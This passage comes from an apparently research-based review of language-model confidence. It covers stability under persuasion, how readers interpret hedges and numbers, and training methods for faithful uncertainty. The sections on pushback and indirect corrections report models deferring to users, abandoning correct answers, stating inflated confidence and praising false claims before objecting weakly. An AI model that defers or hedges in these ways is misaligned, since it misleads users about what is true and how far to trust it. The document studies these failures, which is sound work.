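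Confidence may still have changed on individual questions, because these averages combine answers that became worse with answers that became better, and a fall in one group could offset a rise in the other. Similar confidence before and after a reversal can also be reasonable, because the two scores refer to different answers. If a model is 90% sure of B and three independent advisers, each with 80% accuracy, all say A, the model should become 88% sure of A. Here the peers all repeated one reply, which should have counted for much less than three independent opinions. Either way, a user who saw only the two confidence scores would not learn that the model had changed its answer.

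In a separate test with simple assertions, Jawaid and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned right answers at a rate 6 points above the control, and Inkling at a rate 73 points above it. But Gemini also accepted the fewest valid corrections.

### Persuasion over several turns

Rating a model's confidence only before and after it reverses its answer can miss a decline in between. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six models up to four persuasive messages arguing for a false answer. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, medical research and hate speech. After each message, the researchers checked the model's answer with a separate question that they left out of the conversation.

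In one version, the models also rated their confidence from 0 to 5. When a model eventually changed its answer, its rating started at about 4.2 on average and fell with each message until the change, whereas ratings stayed high when models kept their answers. Stated confidence therefore gave some warning of a reversal, unlike the nearly flat averages in the image experiment. This pattern is consistent with models losing confidence in their current answers as arguments accumulate, even though the arguments were for false claims.

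Asking for these ratings also lowered average resistance to persuasion in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. GPT-4o-mini's resistance fell by 18.7 percentage points on average, while Mistral 7B's rose on factual and medical questions. Huang and colleagues count a question as resisted unless the model first answered correctly and then abandoned that answer, so questions it got wrong from the start also count. Some of the differences could therefore come from changes in initial accuracy. Even so, asking a model for its confidence cannot be assumed to leave its behavior unchanged.

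### Rating the same answer again

The cleanest test of stability is to reword the request for confidence while keeping the answer fixed. Meyer and colleagues used two new prompts in their trivia experiment. One paraphrased the request, and the other asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from one. Ratings changed by less than 0.1 on average, but between 4% and 9% of them changed by at least 0.2. The paraphrase raised the AUROC for DeepSeek Flash from 0.920 to 0.944 but lowered it for Claude Sonnet 5 from 0.959 to 0.927. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

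Other studies also find moderate stability in large models. In *Look It Up* (2025), ratings from two equivalent requests correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions, which leaves 23% to 29% of the variation unshared. Kim and Kang note that studies that change the prompt usually also change the answer being scored, so some of this variation may come from different answers. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports strong agreement between numerical and verbal ratings, especially in larger models such as Claude and GPT.

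*Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models with up to 32 billion parameters gave less stable confidence statements than larger models, particularly when choosing among verbal expressions. It also reports that changing the request for confidence had more effect than changing the request for an answer. These results fit the weak agreement between rating formats that Ghosh and colleagues found in small Qwen models.

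### No inner confidence, a poor report or deference

Changes under pushback could mean that a model has no stable confidence, that it has a stable confidence but reports it badly, or that it defers to the user however confident it is. *Not One Belief* argues that signals cannot all estimate a single underlying confidence if they respond to different messages and disagree in the same conversation. This is correct, but one of the signals could still estimate it while others change for other reasons. Token probability, for example, may rise simply because an answer is easier to repeat once it is in the conversation.

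Deference to the user explains much of the change in answers. Several models gave up firmly held answers as readily as loosely held ones, and Qwen2.5-7B adopted wrong answers to which it then gave a low P(True). Deference explains less of the change in stated confidence. It should have raised Qwen's confidence rating when the user agreed, but the rating fell.

Rewording a prompt involves no pressure from a user, so such pressure cannot explain the changes that Meyer and colleagues measured. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a consistent confidence about the world must be the same for any two prompts with the same meaning, and that a score that depends on wording cannot faithfully represent it. This is too strict a test of whether an inner confidence exists, since a thermometer that is sometimes off by a degree still measures temperature. A noisy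 report of a fairly stable inner confidence would produce the high correlations found in large models, but so would working out a similar estimate afresh each time.

Qwen2.5-7B provides more direct evidence of poor reporting. When the user asked again or agreed, its average P(True) changed by less than 0.01, while its stated confidence fell by 0.10. If P(True) is close to the model's estimate of correctness, that estimate barely changed. But stated confidence may also partly reflect readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran proposes. In that case, being asked again could lower it without making the answer seem less likely to be true.

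## What confidence users read into a model's answers

Readers form their own estimate of how likely a model's answer is to be right, which can differ from both the model's internal confidence and its stated confidence. This estimate depends on the model's hedges and percentages, but also on the answer's length and clarity and on what the reader already knows. A model could therefore report its internal confidence perfectly and still give readers the wrong idea of how far to trust the answer.

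### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared readers' confidence with models' internal confidence. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as UC Irvine (2025) announced. It scores both kinds of confidence against whether the model's answer was right, and the two gaps are the differences between the scores:

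$$\text{calibration gap} = \text{ECE}_{\text{reader}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{model}}$$

$$\text{discrimination gap} = \text{AUROC}_{\text{model}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{reader}}$$

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini (which the paper calls GPT-4o) answered trivia questions. Internal confidence was the rescaled option probability for the exam questions and P(True) for the trivia. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and usually an explanation, but no probabilities. They estimated the chance that each answer was right.

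| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| ECE, readers of default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| ECE, readers of matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUROC, model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUROC, readers of default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUROC, readers of matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With default explanations, the discrimination gap was between 0.14 and 0.19, and readers did only slightly better than guessing. The calibration gap was 0.16 for GPT-3.5 and 0.14 for PaLM2, mostly because readers overestimated these models. It was only 0.02 for GPT-4o mini.

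Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of their internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose as the wording became more certain. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" up to 0.75 and "sure" above that. In these ratings, both gaps were smaller for all three models.

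The improvement comes from filtering, so no participant dealt with a model whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The researchers also chose the cutoffs that gave the best scores on these same ratings. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, readers' AUROC was 0.649 and their ECE was 0.203. Both are still better than with default explanations, but the gains are a little over half those in the table.

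In the exam experiments, matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers but did not make their own answers more accurate. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only a reader who knows a better one or can look it up. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

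### Length and clarity

Longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and the statement of confidence, with no explanation. Across the three models, readers were most confident with long explanations and least confident with none, but their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Both values are low partly because the confidence wording in this comparison was unrelated to accuracy.

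Clear writing can also make an answer seem more trustworthy. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants chose the more trustworthy of two responses, and many picked the objectively worse one when it was clearer, more detailed or easier to act on. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people who saw no explanation or sources agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones (78.2% versus 67.2%). The paper attributes this to its choice of difficult questions, which fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly.

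### Hedges, plain answers and language

*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) isolated the effect of wording by hiding the answers. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", then chose whether to rely on it or look up the answer. All were bilingual and did half the task in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people for each of those three languages.

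Users relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. They tend to rely even more on plain replies such as "The answer is...", which fits the usual practice of scoring an unhedged answer as almost fully decisive. The same people also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English. Hedges are more common in Japanese, so readers may take them as ordinary politeness. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, but its hedges protect readers less if readers discount them.

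It also seems to matter whether the model presents the doubt as its own. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) summarizes the experiment in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) as finding that the first-person phrase "I'm not sure, but..." reduced users' reliance on wrong answers, and that an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

People's reactions are a poor basis for choosing how much uncertainty a model should express. In a 2025 experiment, Xu, Song and Lee found that expressing medium uncertainty produced better results than expressing high or low uncertainty on every measure, regardless of the AI's accuracy. A developer who chose wording by such measures would make the model sound moderately unsure about everything, so readers couldn't use the wording to judge how likely a particular answer is to be right.

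### Trust, reliance and checking

Users' reliance on a model can change while the trust they report stays the same. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight medical questions with responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no information about uncertainty. A second saw the model's stated uncertainty for the whole answer, a third saw it for each reasoning step, and a fourth saw words shaded by their token probabilities.

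| Uncertainty shown | Agreed with the model | Confidence in the model (1–5) | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 3.58 | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Stated, whole answer | 65.7% | 3.50 | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Stated, each step | 66.9% | 3.44 | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Token probabilities | 73.0% | 3.62 | 4.16 | 64.8% |

The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in confidence in the model. But people who saw token probabilities agreed with the model more often, including when it was wrong. People who saw uncertainty for each step checked less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw no uncertainty, and ran web searches on 25% instead of 34%. Showing people internal confidence directly therefore didn't make them more careful, although the displays differed in format as well as in the kind of confidence they showed.

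In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), risk warnings about AI health information lowered trust on every scale, but people remained just as confident in their decisions about whether to rely on it. The effects of an AI's confidence are often modest. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that people's confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI was more certain. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers, and its influence depended on the quality of the explanation.

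Showing users a badly calibrated confidence number can do harm. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked people yes-or-no reasoning questions. People averaged 66% accuracy and 70% confidence, so they were overconfident by 4 points. The three models whose answers they later saw were overconfident by 22 to 30 points.

In a second experiment, participants answered a question, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Seeing the model's answer raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but their confidence rose more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's stated confidence. Adding the stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy.

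The harm came mainly from answers the models gave with 80 to 90% confidence. These answers did not improve people's accuracy, but they raised people's overconfidence by 13 points when they did not see the model's stated confidence and by 16 points when they did. The line that Sun and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's results implies that its answers at 85% confidence were right only about 41% of the time, which is worse than guessing on a yes-or-no question, and readers had no way to know this. The experiment does not show how a calibrated percentage would have affected them.

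### Indirect corrections

A model can also understate its confidence that a user is wrong. *Pushback in a Haystack* (October 2026) asked seven models for study materials or academic papers in prompts that contained a false statement. The models objected in 65.3% of their responses, less often than when asked directly whether the statement was true. Many objections were indirect, such as calling the claim "increasingly viewed as an oversimplification", and some responses praised or confirmed the claim first.

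In the crowd study, 300 speakers of English, German or Chinese rated how accurate false statements were before and after reading such responses. Among English and German speakers, only explicit corrections reliably lowered the ratings. After an indirect correction, speakers of each of these two languages rated the false statement inaccurate 29% of the time. Even after an explicit correction, they did so only 47% of the time in English and 44% in German.

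Chinese speakers changed their beliefs significantly only when the response contained an affirmation of the claim followed by an indirect objection. This odd result may be chance, since an even split across three languages and four types of response would put about 25 people in each combination. Participants were also looking for search terms rather than checking facts, and the responses averaged 47 lines, of which usually only two or three contained the objection. Some participants may have missed the correction rather than misinterpreted it.

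### A faithful "likely" that misleads

Suppose a model labels each of 100 answers "likely", its internal confidence in each is 0.70, and 70 of them are right. The model is calibrated, and its faithfulness score is 1 because the median rating of "likely" in Tian and colleagues' survey was also 0.70. But a reader who takes "likely" to mean 90% would expect about 90 of the answers to be right.

If checking an answer takes a reader 2 minutes and each missed error wastes 10, an unchecked answer wastes $10(1-p)$ minutes on average, where $p$ is the chance that it is right. Checking saves time whenever $p$ is below 0.8. If 70 of 100 answers are right, the reader should check them all, which would take 200 minutes. A reader who believes that $p$ is 0.9 checks none and loses 300 minutes to the 30 errors.

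According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. They also take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A patient could therefore infer a higher probability from "possible" in an answer about cancer than in one about a mild rash. Choosing words by their average meaning does not prevent these misreadings. If a model uses "likely" to mean 70%, a reader who takes it to mean 50% and another who takes it to mean 90% are each off by 20 percentage points, even though their average is correct.

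Percentages remove the ambiguity of the word, but *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) notes that people with weak number skills often misinterpret them.

### Correcting the speaker or the listener

One remedy is to fit the model's words to how readers interpret them, as Eikema and colleagues do with their scale of hedges. Most models could probably follow such a scale. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions and found that most converted words to numbers and back coherently, though a few did no better than chance. Rathi and colleagues' results suggest that each language would need its own scale.

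Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, adjust percentages instead. They start from prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, in which a displayed probability $p$ has the weight

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

With $\gamma = 0.71$, the value they use for Americans, people treat a displayed 70% as if it were only about 60%. Their program compensates by displaying about 85% when the calibrated probability is 70%. In experiments on rain forecasts and loans, people's decisions followed the adjusted numbers more closely than the calibrated ones, while reported trust did not change. However, people who follow a prediction more closely do not necessarily make better decisions, and displaying 85% when the model's confidence is 70% is deliberately unfaithful to that confidence.

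The other remedy is for readers to learn what a model's confidence means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to use only an AI's confidence to judge whether it was right, and gave them feedback after each of 50 trials. The AI was right half the time.

| AI's confidence | People's accuracy, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
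| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed, so higher meant less accurate | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers model this learning with a formula that converts the displayed confidence $c$ into the reader's belief $v$:

$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is baseline trust and $w$ is sensitivity to the AI's confidence. The average starting values, 0.60 and 0.69, imply that people initially took 70% to mean about 77%. An upward adjustment like that of Nizri and colleagues would have made this error worse. With feedback, people adjusted both values, but 44% of those in the reversed condition did not learn the pattern.

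Learning would be much harder in ordinary use. In this experiment, the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of them correctly. In Kim and Kang's tests of real models, stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.70. Users also rarely find out whether each answer was right, and what they learn about one model may not apply to another.

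A reader who learns that answers given with "90%" confidence are right 70% of the time can adjust for this and close the calibration gap. The adjustment doesn't change how the answers rank by confidence, so it can't close the discrimination gap. Closing that gap requires a more informative signal from the model or other evidence. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025), some participants who saw ten responses to the same question judged accuracy by how much the responses agreed, though this method would miss an error that the model repeats every time.

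The model's stated confidence must therefore be corrected first, and it should match the model's accuracy rather than be exaggerated to suit inexperienced readers. Readers who have learned how often answers marked 85% are right no longer need the exaggeration, and changing the scale later would make their experience misleading.

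## Training and prompting models to state their internal confidence

Most methods for training a model's stated confidence aim to improve calibration by matching it to correctness. A smaller group matches it to the model's internal confidence, usually measured by agreement among its sampled answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) makes the same distinction and names two methods of the second kind, one that uses prompts and one that uses reinforcement learning.

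Suppose a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in all 20 samples. Its sampling agreement is 1, so a method that targets internal confidence should train it to say "certain", while one that targets correctness should train it to sound doubtful because every answer is wrong. If the model instead answers Canberra in 14 samples and Sydney in six, both targets for "Canberra" are 0.70, because the samples that agree with a correct answer are also correct. The two targets therefore differ only on wrong answers.

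Measuring sampling agreement takes only the model and a set of questions, while methods that target correctness also need the right answers. *Position* (2026) notes that a model cannot compute these for itself. Miao and Ungar's method, which steers stated confidence toward a probe's estimate, belongs with the correctness methods because the probe was trained on graded answers.

### Prompts that describe a self-aware model

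*MetaFaith* changes only the prompt. It uses a strong model, GPT-4o or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write instructions for other models. The most effective instructions describe the model as having high metacognitive sensitivity and include examples of hedging phrases. These instructions go in the system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message. A plain request to hedge when uncertain accompanies the question.

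The instructions raised a model's average cMFG over ten datasets by up to 0.24 compared with the plain request alone, with little change in accuracy. On PopQA, GPT-4o mini rose from 0.57 to 0.75 and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 0.60 to about 0.73. With instructions that included the hedging examples but no description of metacognition, the models still scored about 0.69 and 0.67, so at least half of the gain came from showing them which phrases to use. A model that always used "about even" would also score 0.75, so these scores don't show that the models hedged more on answers with lower internal confidence. Human raters preferred the new responses to those from the plain request 83% of the time.

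The same paper reports that methods designed for correctness can harm faithfulness. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities to fit its accuracy, raised cMFG in eight of 16 comparisons and lowered it in five. Two other methods reduced it from above 0.50 to between 0.10 and 0.29. A score below 0.20 is impossible if every answer makes one claim and all ten confidence bins contain answers, so some bins were probably empty and counted as zero. This makes the size of the harm uncertain.

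### Fine-tuning on hedged answers

Eikema and colleagues build training examples from a model's own answers, in a method they call Faithful Uncertainty Tuning:

1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. For each answer, find the share of the other nine that do not contradict it.
3. Convert this share into one of nine hedges, from "impossible" (up to 0.1) through "possible" (0.4 to 0.55) to "certain" (above 0.9).
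4. Have another language model work the hedge into the answer, or simply add a sentence such as "It is likely."
5. Fine-tune the model on the results.

Training on all ten answers, including the rare ones, is meant to teach the model to hedge without changing how often it gives each answer. The researchers used 5,654 PopQA questions and three models (OLMo2 7B, OLMo2 13B and Tülu 3 8B). Preparing the data took 15 hours and training each model 2.5 hours on a single H100 chip.

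Working hedges into the answers raised cMFG on PopQA from 0.52 or 0.53 to between 0.71 and 0.79. Adding sentences instead raised it less, to between 0.59 and 0.73. The 13B model scored almost as high on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points across the three sets. Both OLMo2 models scored above 0.75, about the highest score possible from repeating a single hedge, so their hedges probably varied with their confidence.

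The wording can still mislead readers. The 13B model attached "impossible" or "almost impossible" to 54% of its PopQA answers. Its sentence "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us" contains its best guess and correctly indicates that its sampled answers differ, but a reader would take the sentence as a denial that he directed it.

### Rewarding faithful scores

Liu and colleagues use reinforcement learning instead of fixed examples. The model gives a confidence score for each sentence it writes, and the reward is higher when the scores are close to the sentences' sampling agreement. The model also predicts what share of its scores will be close enough. The accuracy of this prediction is

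$$Z = 1-(F_{\text{predicted}}-F_{\text{measured}})^2$$

where $F$ is that share. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, those with a higher $Z$ have more influence on the training. The reward also includes correctness and ordinary calibration, so the target is not purely internal. After training, a separate language model can turn the scores into hedges.

The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and compared the methods on ten datasets. Faithfulness here is a version of cMFG adjusted for models whose internal confidence covers a narrow range:

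| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness | Accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without $Z$ | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Reinforcement learning with $Z$ | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Fine-tuning on hedged answers lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 points, far more than Eikema and colleagues found in their own models. The untrained Llama's scores are a less certain baseline, because on all ten datasets they equal the scores *MetaFaith* gives for that model's best prompt under the original cMFG. This suggests that the first row uses a different formula from the rest. Better evidence comes from PopQA, where the final method worked about equally well at every level of sampling agreement, which would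 be impossible for a model that always gave the same score.

### CogAlign and its mixed target

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, present CogAlign as a way to match stated confidence to a model's internal beliefs. Its target nevertheless depends mainly on correctness. For each question, the researchers sample ten answers and find the share that are right, $a$, and the share that decline to answer, $u$. They also group the wrong answers by meaning and compute the entropy of the groups, $E$, scaled so that it cannot exceed 1. If no answer is right, the target is

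$$0.25\,(1-u)(1-E)$$

If at least one is right, refusals count as another group in $E$, and the target is

$$a+0.25\,(1-a)\,E$$

If a model is asked for the capital of Australia ten times and always answers "Sydney", the target confidence is 0.25, although the sampling agreement is 1. If it answers "Sydney" nine times and "Canberra" once, the target is 0.10, so getting one answer right lowers the target. The target is also set for the question as a whole, not for each answer. A model that usually answers "Canberra" but this time answers "Sydney" therefore gets the highest reward for stating the confidence that suits "Canberra".

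Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on trivia and common-sense questions. On new questions of the same kinds, ECE fell from 0.265 to 0.075 for Llama and from 0.273 to 0.078 for Mistral, while accuracy changed by at most half a point. AUROC rose from 0.594 to 0.642 for Llama and from 0.610 to 0.727 for Mistral. ECE also fell for both models on four other datasets. Without the entropy term, training on the share of right answers alone gave higher ECEs of 0.102 for Llama and 0.148 for Mistral, so the term helped.

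These scores all compare stated confidence with correctness. Another test used questions that the model had answered only wrongly and with widely varying answers, so both its internal confidence and its accuracy were low. Training lowered average stated confidence on these questions from 9.3 to 5.4 out of 10, still far above the reward formula's target of at most 0.5.

### A failed distillation and its rescue

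In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli describes a preregistered attempt to make Gemma 3 4B state, in a single reply, a confidence that matches its accuracy over ten samples. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the confidence label for each question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Despite the paper's title, these labels measure correctness, not consistency, so ten identical wrong answers get a label of 5%.

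The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This removed nearly every example of low confidence and left 1,107 questions, most of them labeled 95%. The model learned to state high confidence every time. On new questions, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter also removed the questions on which labels based on agreement would have differed from labels based on correctness.

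Cacioli then trained on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the entropy of the model's first-token probabilities. A control model trained on shuffled labels scored 0.501, so practice with the format does not explain the gain. The model trained on the real labels almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. These extreme values reflect its training data, in which 85% of questions had drawn either ten right answers or none. Accuracy still fell by 7.5 points, and AUROC reached only 0.616 on exam questions, which were not part of the training.

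### What training changed inside a model

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B after training it to state its confidence. For a stated confidence $p$, the reward is $2p-p^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

$$q(2p-p^2)-(1-q)p^2 = 2qp-p^2$$

which is highest when $p=q$, so this is another correctness target. Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

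Training changed the model's next-token probabilities mostly at the digit that states its confidence and changed them little in the reasoning. Guo and colleagues also measured whether responses with similar hidden states at that digit before training still had similar ones afterward. The score was close to the maximum of 1 in every layer. A second version of the model, trained to insert a warning marker when its reasoning seemed unreliable, became less similar to the original in the late layers, although its weights had changed by a similar amount.

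The researchers conclude that training to state confidence sharpened a signal the model already had. The similarity measure alone cannot establish this, because it mainly reflects the largest differences between hidden states and could miss a small new component that carries the confidence. Cacioli's study of another model, Gemma, offers some support. A probe on Gemma's last layer before confidence training had an AUROC of 0.805, higher than that of the rescued model's stated confidence, so the training did not have to supply new information about correctness.

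Guo and colleagues also swapped hidden states between the original and trained models. Swapping the hidden state at the confidence digit changed the output very little, while swaps at random points in the reasoning changed it more. This suggests that the stated confidence depends on information spread across the earlier text, but they swapped only one position at a time and call the evidence suggestive.

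### Reading a state or recognizing a question

Yona and colleagues warn that a model could learn to hedge faithfully from cues such as rare names, without using any information about itself. Cacioli raises a similar risk, that Gemma may have learned to recognize the kinds of questions it always gets right or always gets wrong. In Guo and colleagues' model, the correlation between stated confidence and the success rate on a question rose from 0.18 to 0.52, while confidence typically varied half as much between answers to the same question. This is consistent with the model having learned to grade questions, although less noise in its ratings would have the same effect.

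Question difficulty alone cannot explain every result. After fine-tuning, OLMo2 13B called it "very likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else* and "almost impossible" that Hartman Genus did. However, another model could probably have made the same judgement from the names.

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering, and read the predictions from a probe instead of the model's text. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one option, even if that option was wrong. For Qwen3.5-9B, the predictions' correlation on new medical topics was 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. On new kinds of arithmetic problems, it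 was 0.84 with consistency and 0.99 with accuracy.

Training for correctness may therefore teach a model to state something closer to its internal confidence on unfamiliar topics, where it would again have high confidence in "Sydney". This would be expected if the models were reading their own states. But different models tend to do well on the same questions, and Yax and colleagues' main comparisons do not include an outside predictor trained to make the same predictions.

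Telling the two explanations apart requires such an outsider. Researchers would train a model and a nearly identical one on the same examples, which pair the first model's answers with its sampling agreement. They would then check which model's ratings of the first model's new answers follow that agreement more closely. *Would this change your answer?* calls this comparison the standard test of privileged access, but applies it to predictions about altered prompts. Xiao and colleagues made a similar comparison on correctness. No published study appears to have run the test on stated confidence trained to match sampling agreement.

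Another test would change the model and keep the questions the same. Binder and colleagues did this when they altered GPT-4o's behavior and checked whether its predictions about itself changed to match. After the confidence training, researchers could teach the model a few hundred obscure facts, without confidence labels, until its sampled answers about them agreed. A model that bases its stated confidence on how a question looks would still hedge about those facts, while one that uses its internal state would stop hedging about them but continue to hedge about equally obscure facts it had not been taught.

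## When a stated confidence is an honest self-report

Training can give a model well-calibrated numbers that have nothing to do with its own state, so good calibration does not make "I'm 70% sure" an honest self-report. Calling it one depends on five premises:

1. The model has an internal state that deserves the name confidence.
2. The statement is about that state.
3. The statement varies because the state varies.
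4. This link survives changes of wording and pressure from a user.
5. The hearer understands the statement as it was meant.

None of them requires the answer to be right.

### A state that deserves the name

Keeling and Street doubt that anyone has established the first premise. They don't count models' own reports as evidence for it, because training teaches models to mimic human language, including expressions of certainty. A better argument would show that confidence best explains something models can do. Probes that use hidden states to predict whether a statement is true provide a little support, but Keeling and Street note that desires could produce the same result if their strength happened to correlate with truth. An internal marker that only separated true from false would not be enough either, because confidence comes in degrees.

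One reply is to define confidence by what it does. In *Truthful AI*, a proposal for standards on what AI systems may assert, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) expect the beliefs ascribed by a good method to predict what the system does where it acts competently, and to correspond naturally to the computations behind its behavior. Some Gemma models have a state that partly meets these conditions, since steering it toward low confidence made them abstain more often. That state counts as confidence in a limited sense, even if it partly reflects readiness to commit to an answer, as Kumaran proposes. But the evidence comes from a few models answering multiple-choice questions.

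An engineer who wants only calibrated numbers does not need this premise, because a number can be useful whether or not it reflects an inner state. Keeling and Street consider this reading but reject it as an account of what researchers mean, since many researchers say they want models to be honest about their internal states.

### Looking at the world instead of inward

A statement can vary with an internal state without being about it. Singh and colleagues give the example of a model that uses its hidden states to label the sentiment of a text. Nobody would say that it is introspecting on those states. Ordinary statements of confidence are also about the world. As Lin and colleagues observe, someone who says a vaccine is likely to work expresses confidence about the vaccine. When a model says "I'm 70% sure it's Canberra", it could likewise be making a claim about Australia's capital rather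 than reporting its own internal state.

Philosophers have faced the same problem with people. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans argues that someone asked "Do you think there is going to be a third world war?" would attend to the same facts as if they were asked whether there will be one. Alex Byrne turned this into a rule, "If p, believe that you believe that p." Someone who judges that it is raining and follows the rule will be right about their own belief even if they are wrong about the rain. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (Blog of the APA, 2025) describes such "transparency accounts" as among the more promising explanations of self-knowledge.

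The same idea applies to confidence. A model could weigh the case for Canberra and say how strong it is, and the report would be sincere without the model observing its own internal states. Singh and colleagues' criticism does not rule this out, because they criticize the claim that models inspect their own hidden states, and they treat transparency as a separate view. The report would still be sincere if an outsider could predict the model's confidence as well as the model itself could, because a nearly identical model that weighed the same evidence would reach nearly the same number.

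*Two Approaches to Transparency* (2011) points out an ambiguity in the account. A person who answers "yes" to the question about war has made a judgement, but it could be about the world or about themselves. The philosopher Richard Moran connects the two through commitment. In his view, being aware of a belief means being aware of one's commitment to its truth. This resembles Kumaran's commitment reading, but Moran's commitment has to be based on the evidence, whereas the part of stated confidence that Kumaran isolated predicted abstention and not correctness.

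Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, objects that looking outward often creates the belief it seems to discover. Someone with no opinion about the weather can hear "Do you believe it's raining?", look out of the window and truthfully say yes, but they didn't believe it when they heard the question. Gertler compares this to finding out whether your toes are wiggling by trying to wiggle them. To learn what you already believed, you can use only evidence you already had. Most people can tell at once that they believe there are no bicycles on the moon, even if they have never considered it, by consulting what they already know. Gertler counts this as looking inward.

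Gertler's objection matters here because models usually state their confidence after answering. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.70, then reconsiders the question and says it is 95% sure. On Gareth Evans's account, that can be a sincere report of the second judgement, but it would still mislead a user who wanted to know how close the model had come to saying "Sydney". A model can also treat its finished answer as new evidence, since Gemma 3 12B became more confident when it saw its earlier choice. But some of the judgement forms before the model is asked for a rating, because in Gemma 3 27B a hidden state from before the request helped to set the rating.

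### Whether the statement follows the state

In ordinary chat, the third premise often fails because models rarely hedge unless asked to, as *MetaFaith* also reports. When they do state numbers, the correlation with internal confidence is usually weak, and a shared cause such as the difficulty of the question could produce it. Gemma 3 27B provides better evidence because its confidence ratings changed when researchers altered its hidden states.

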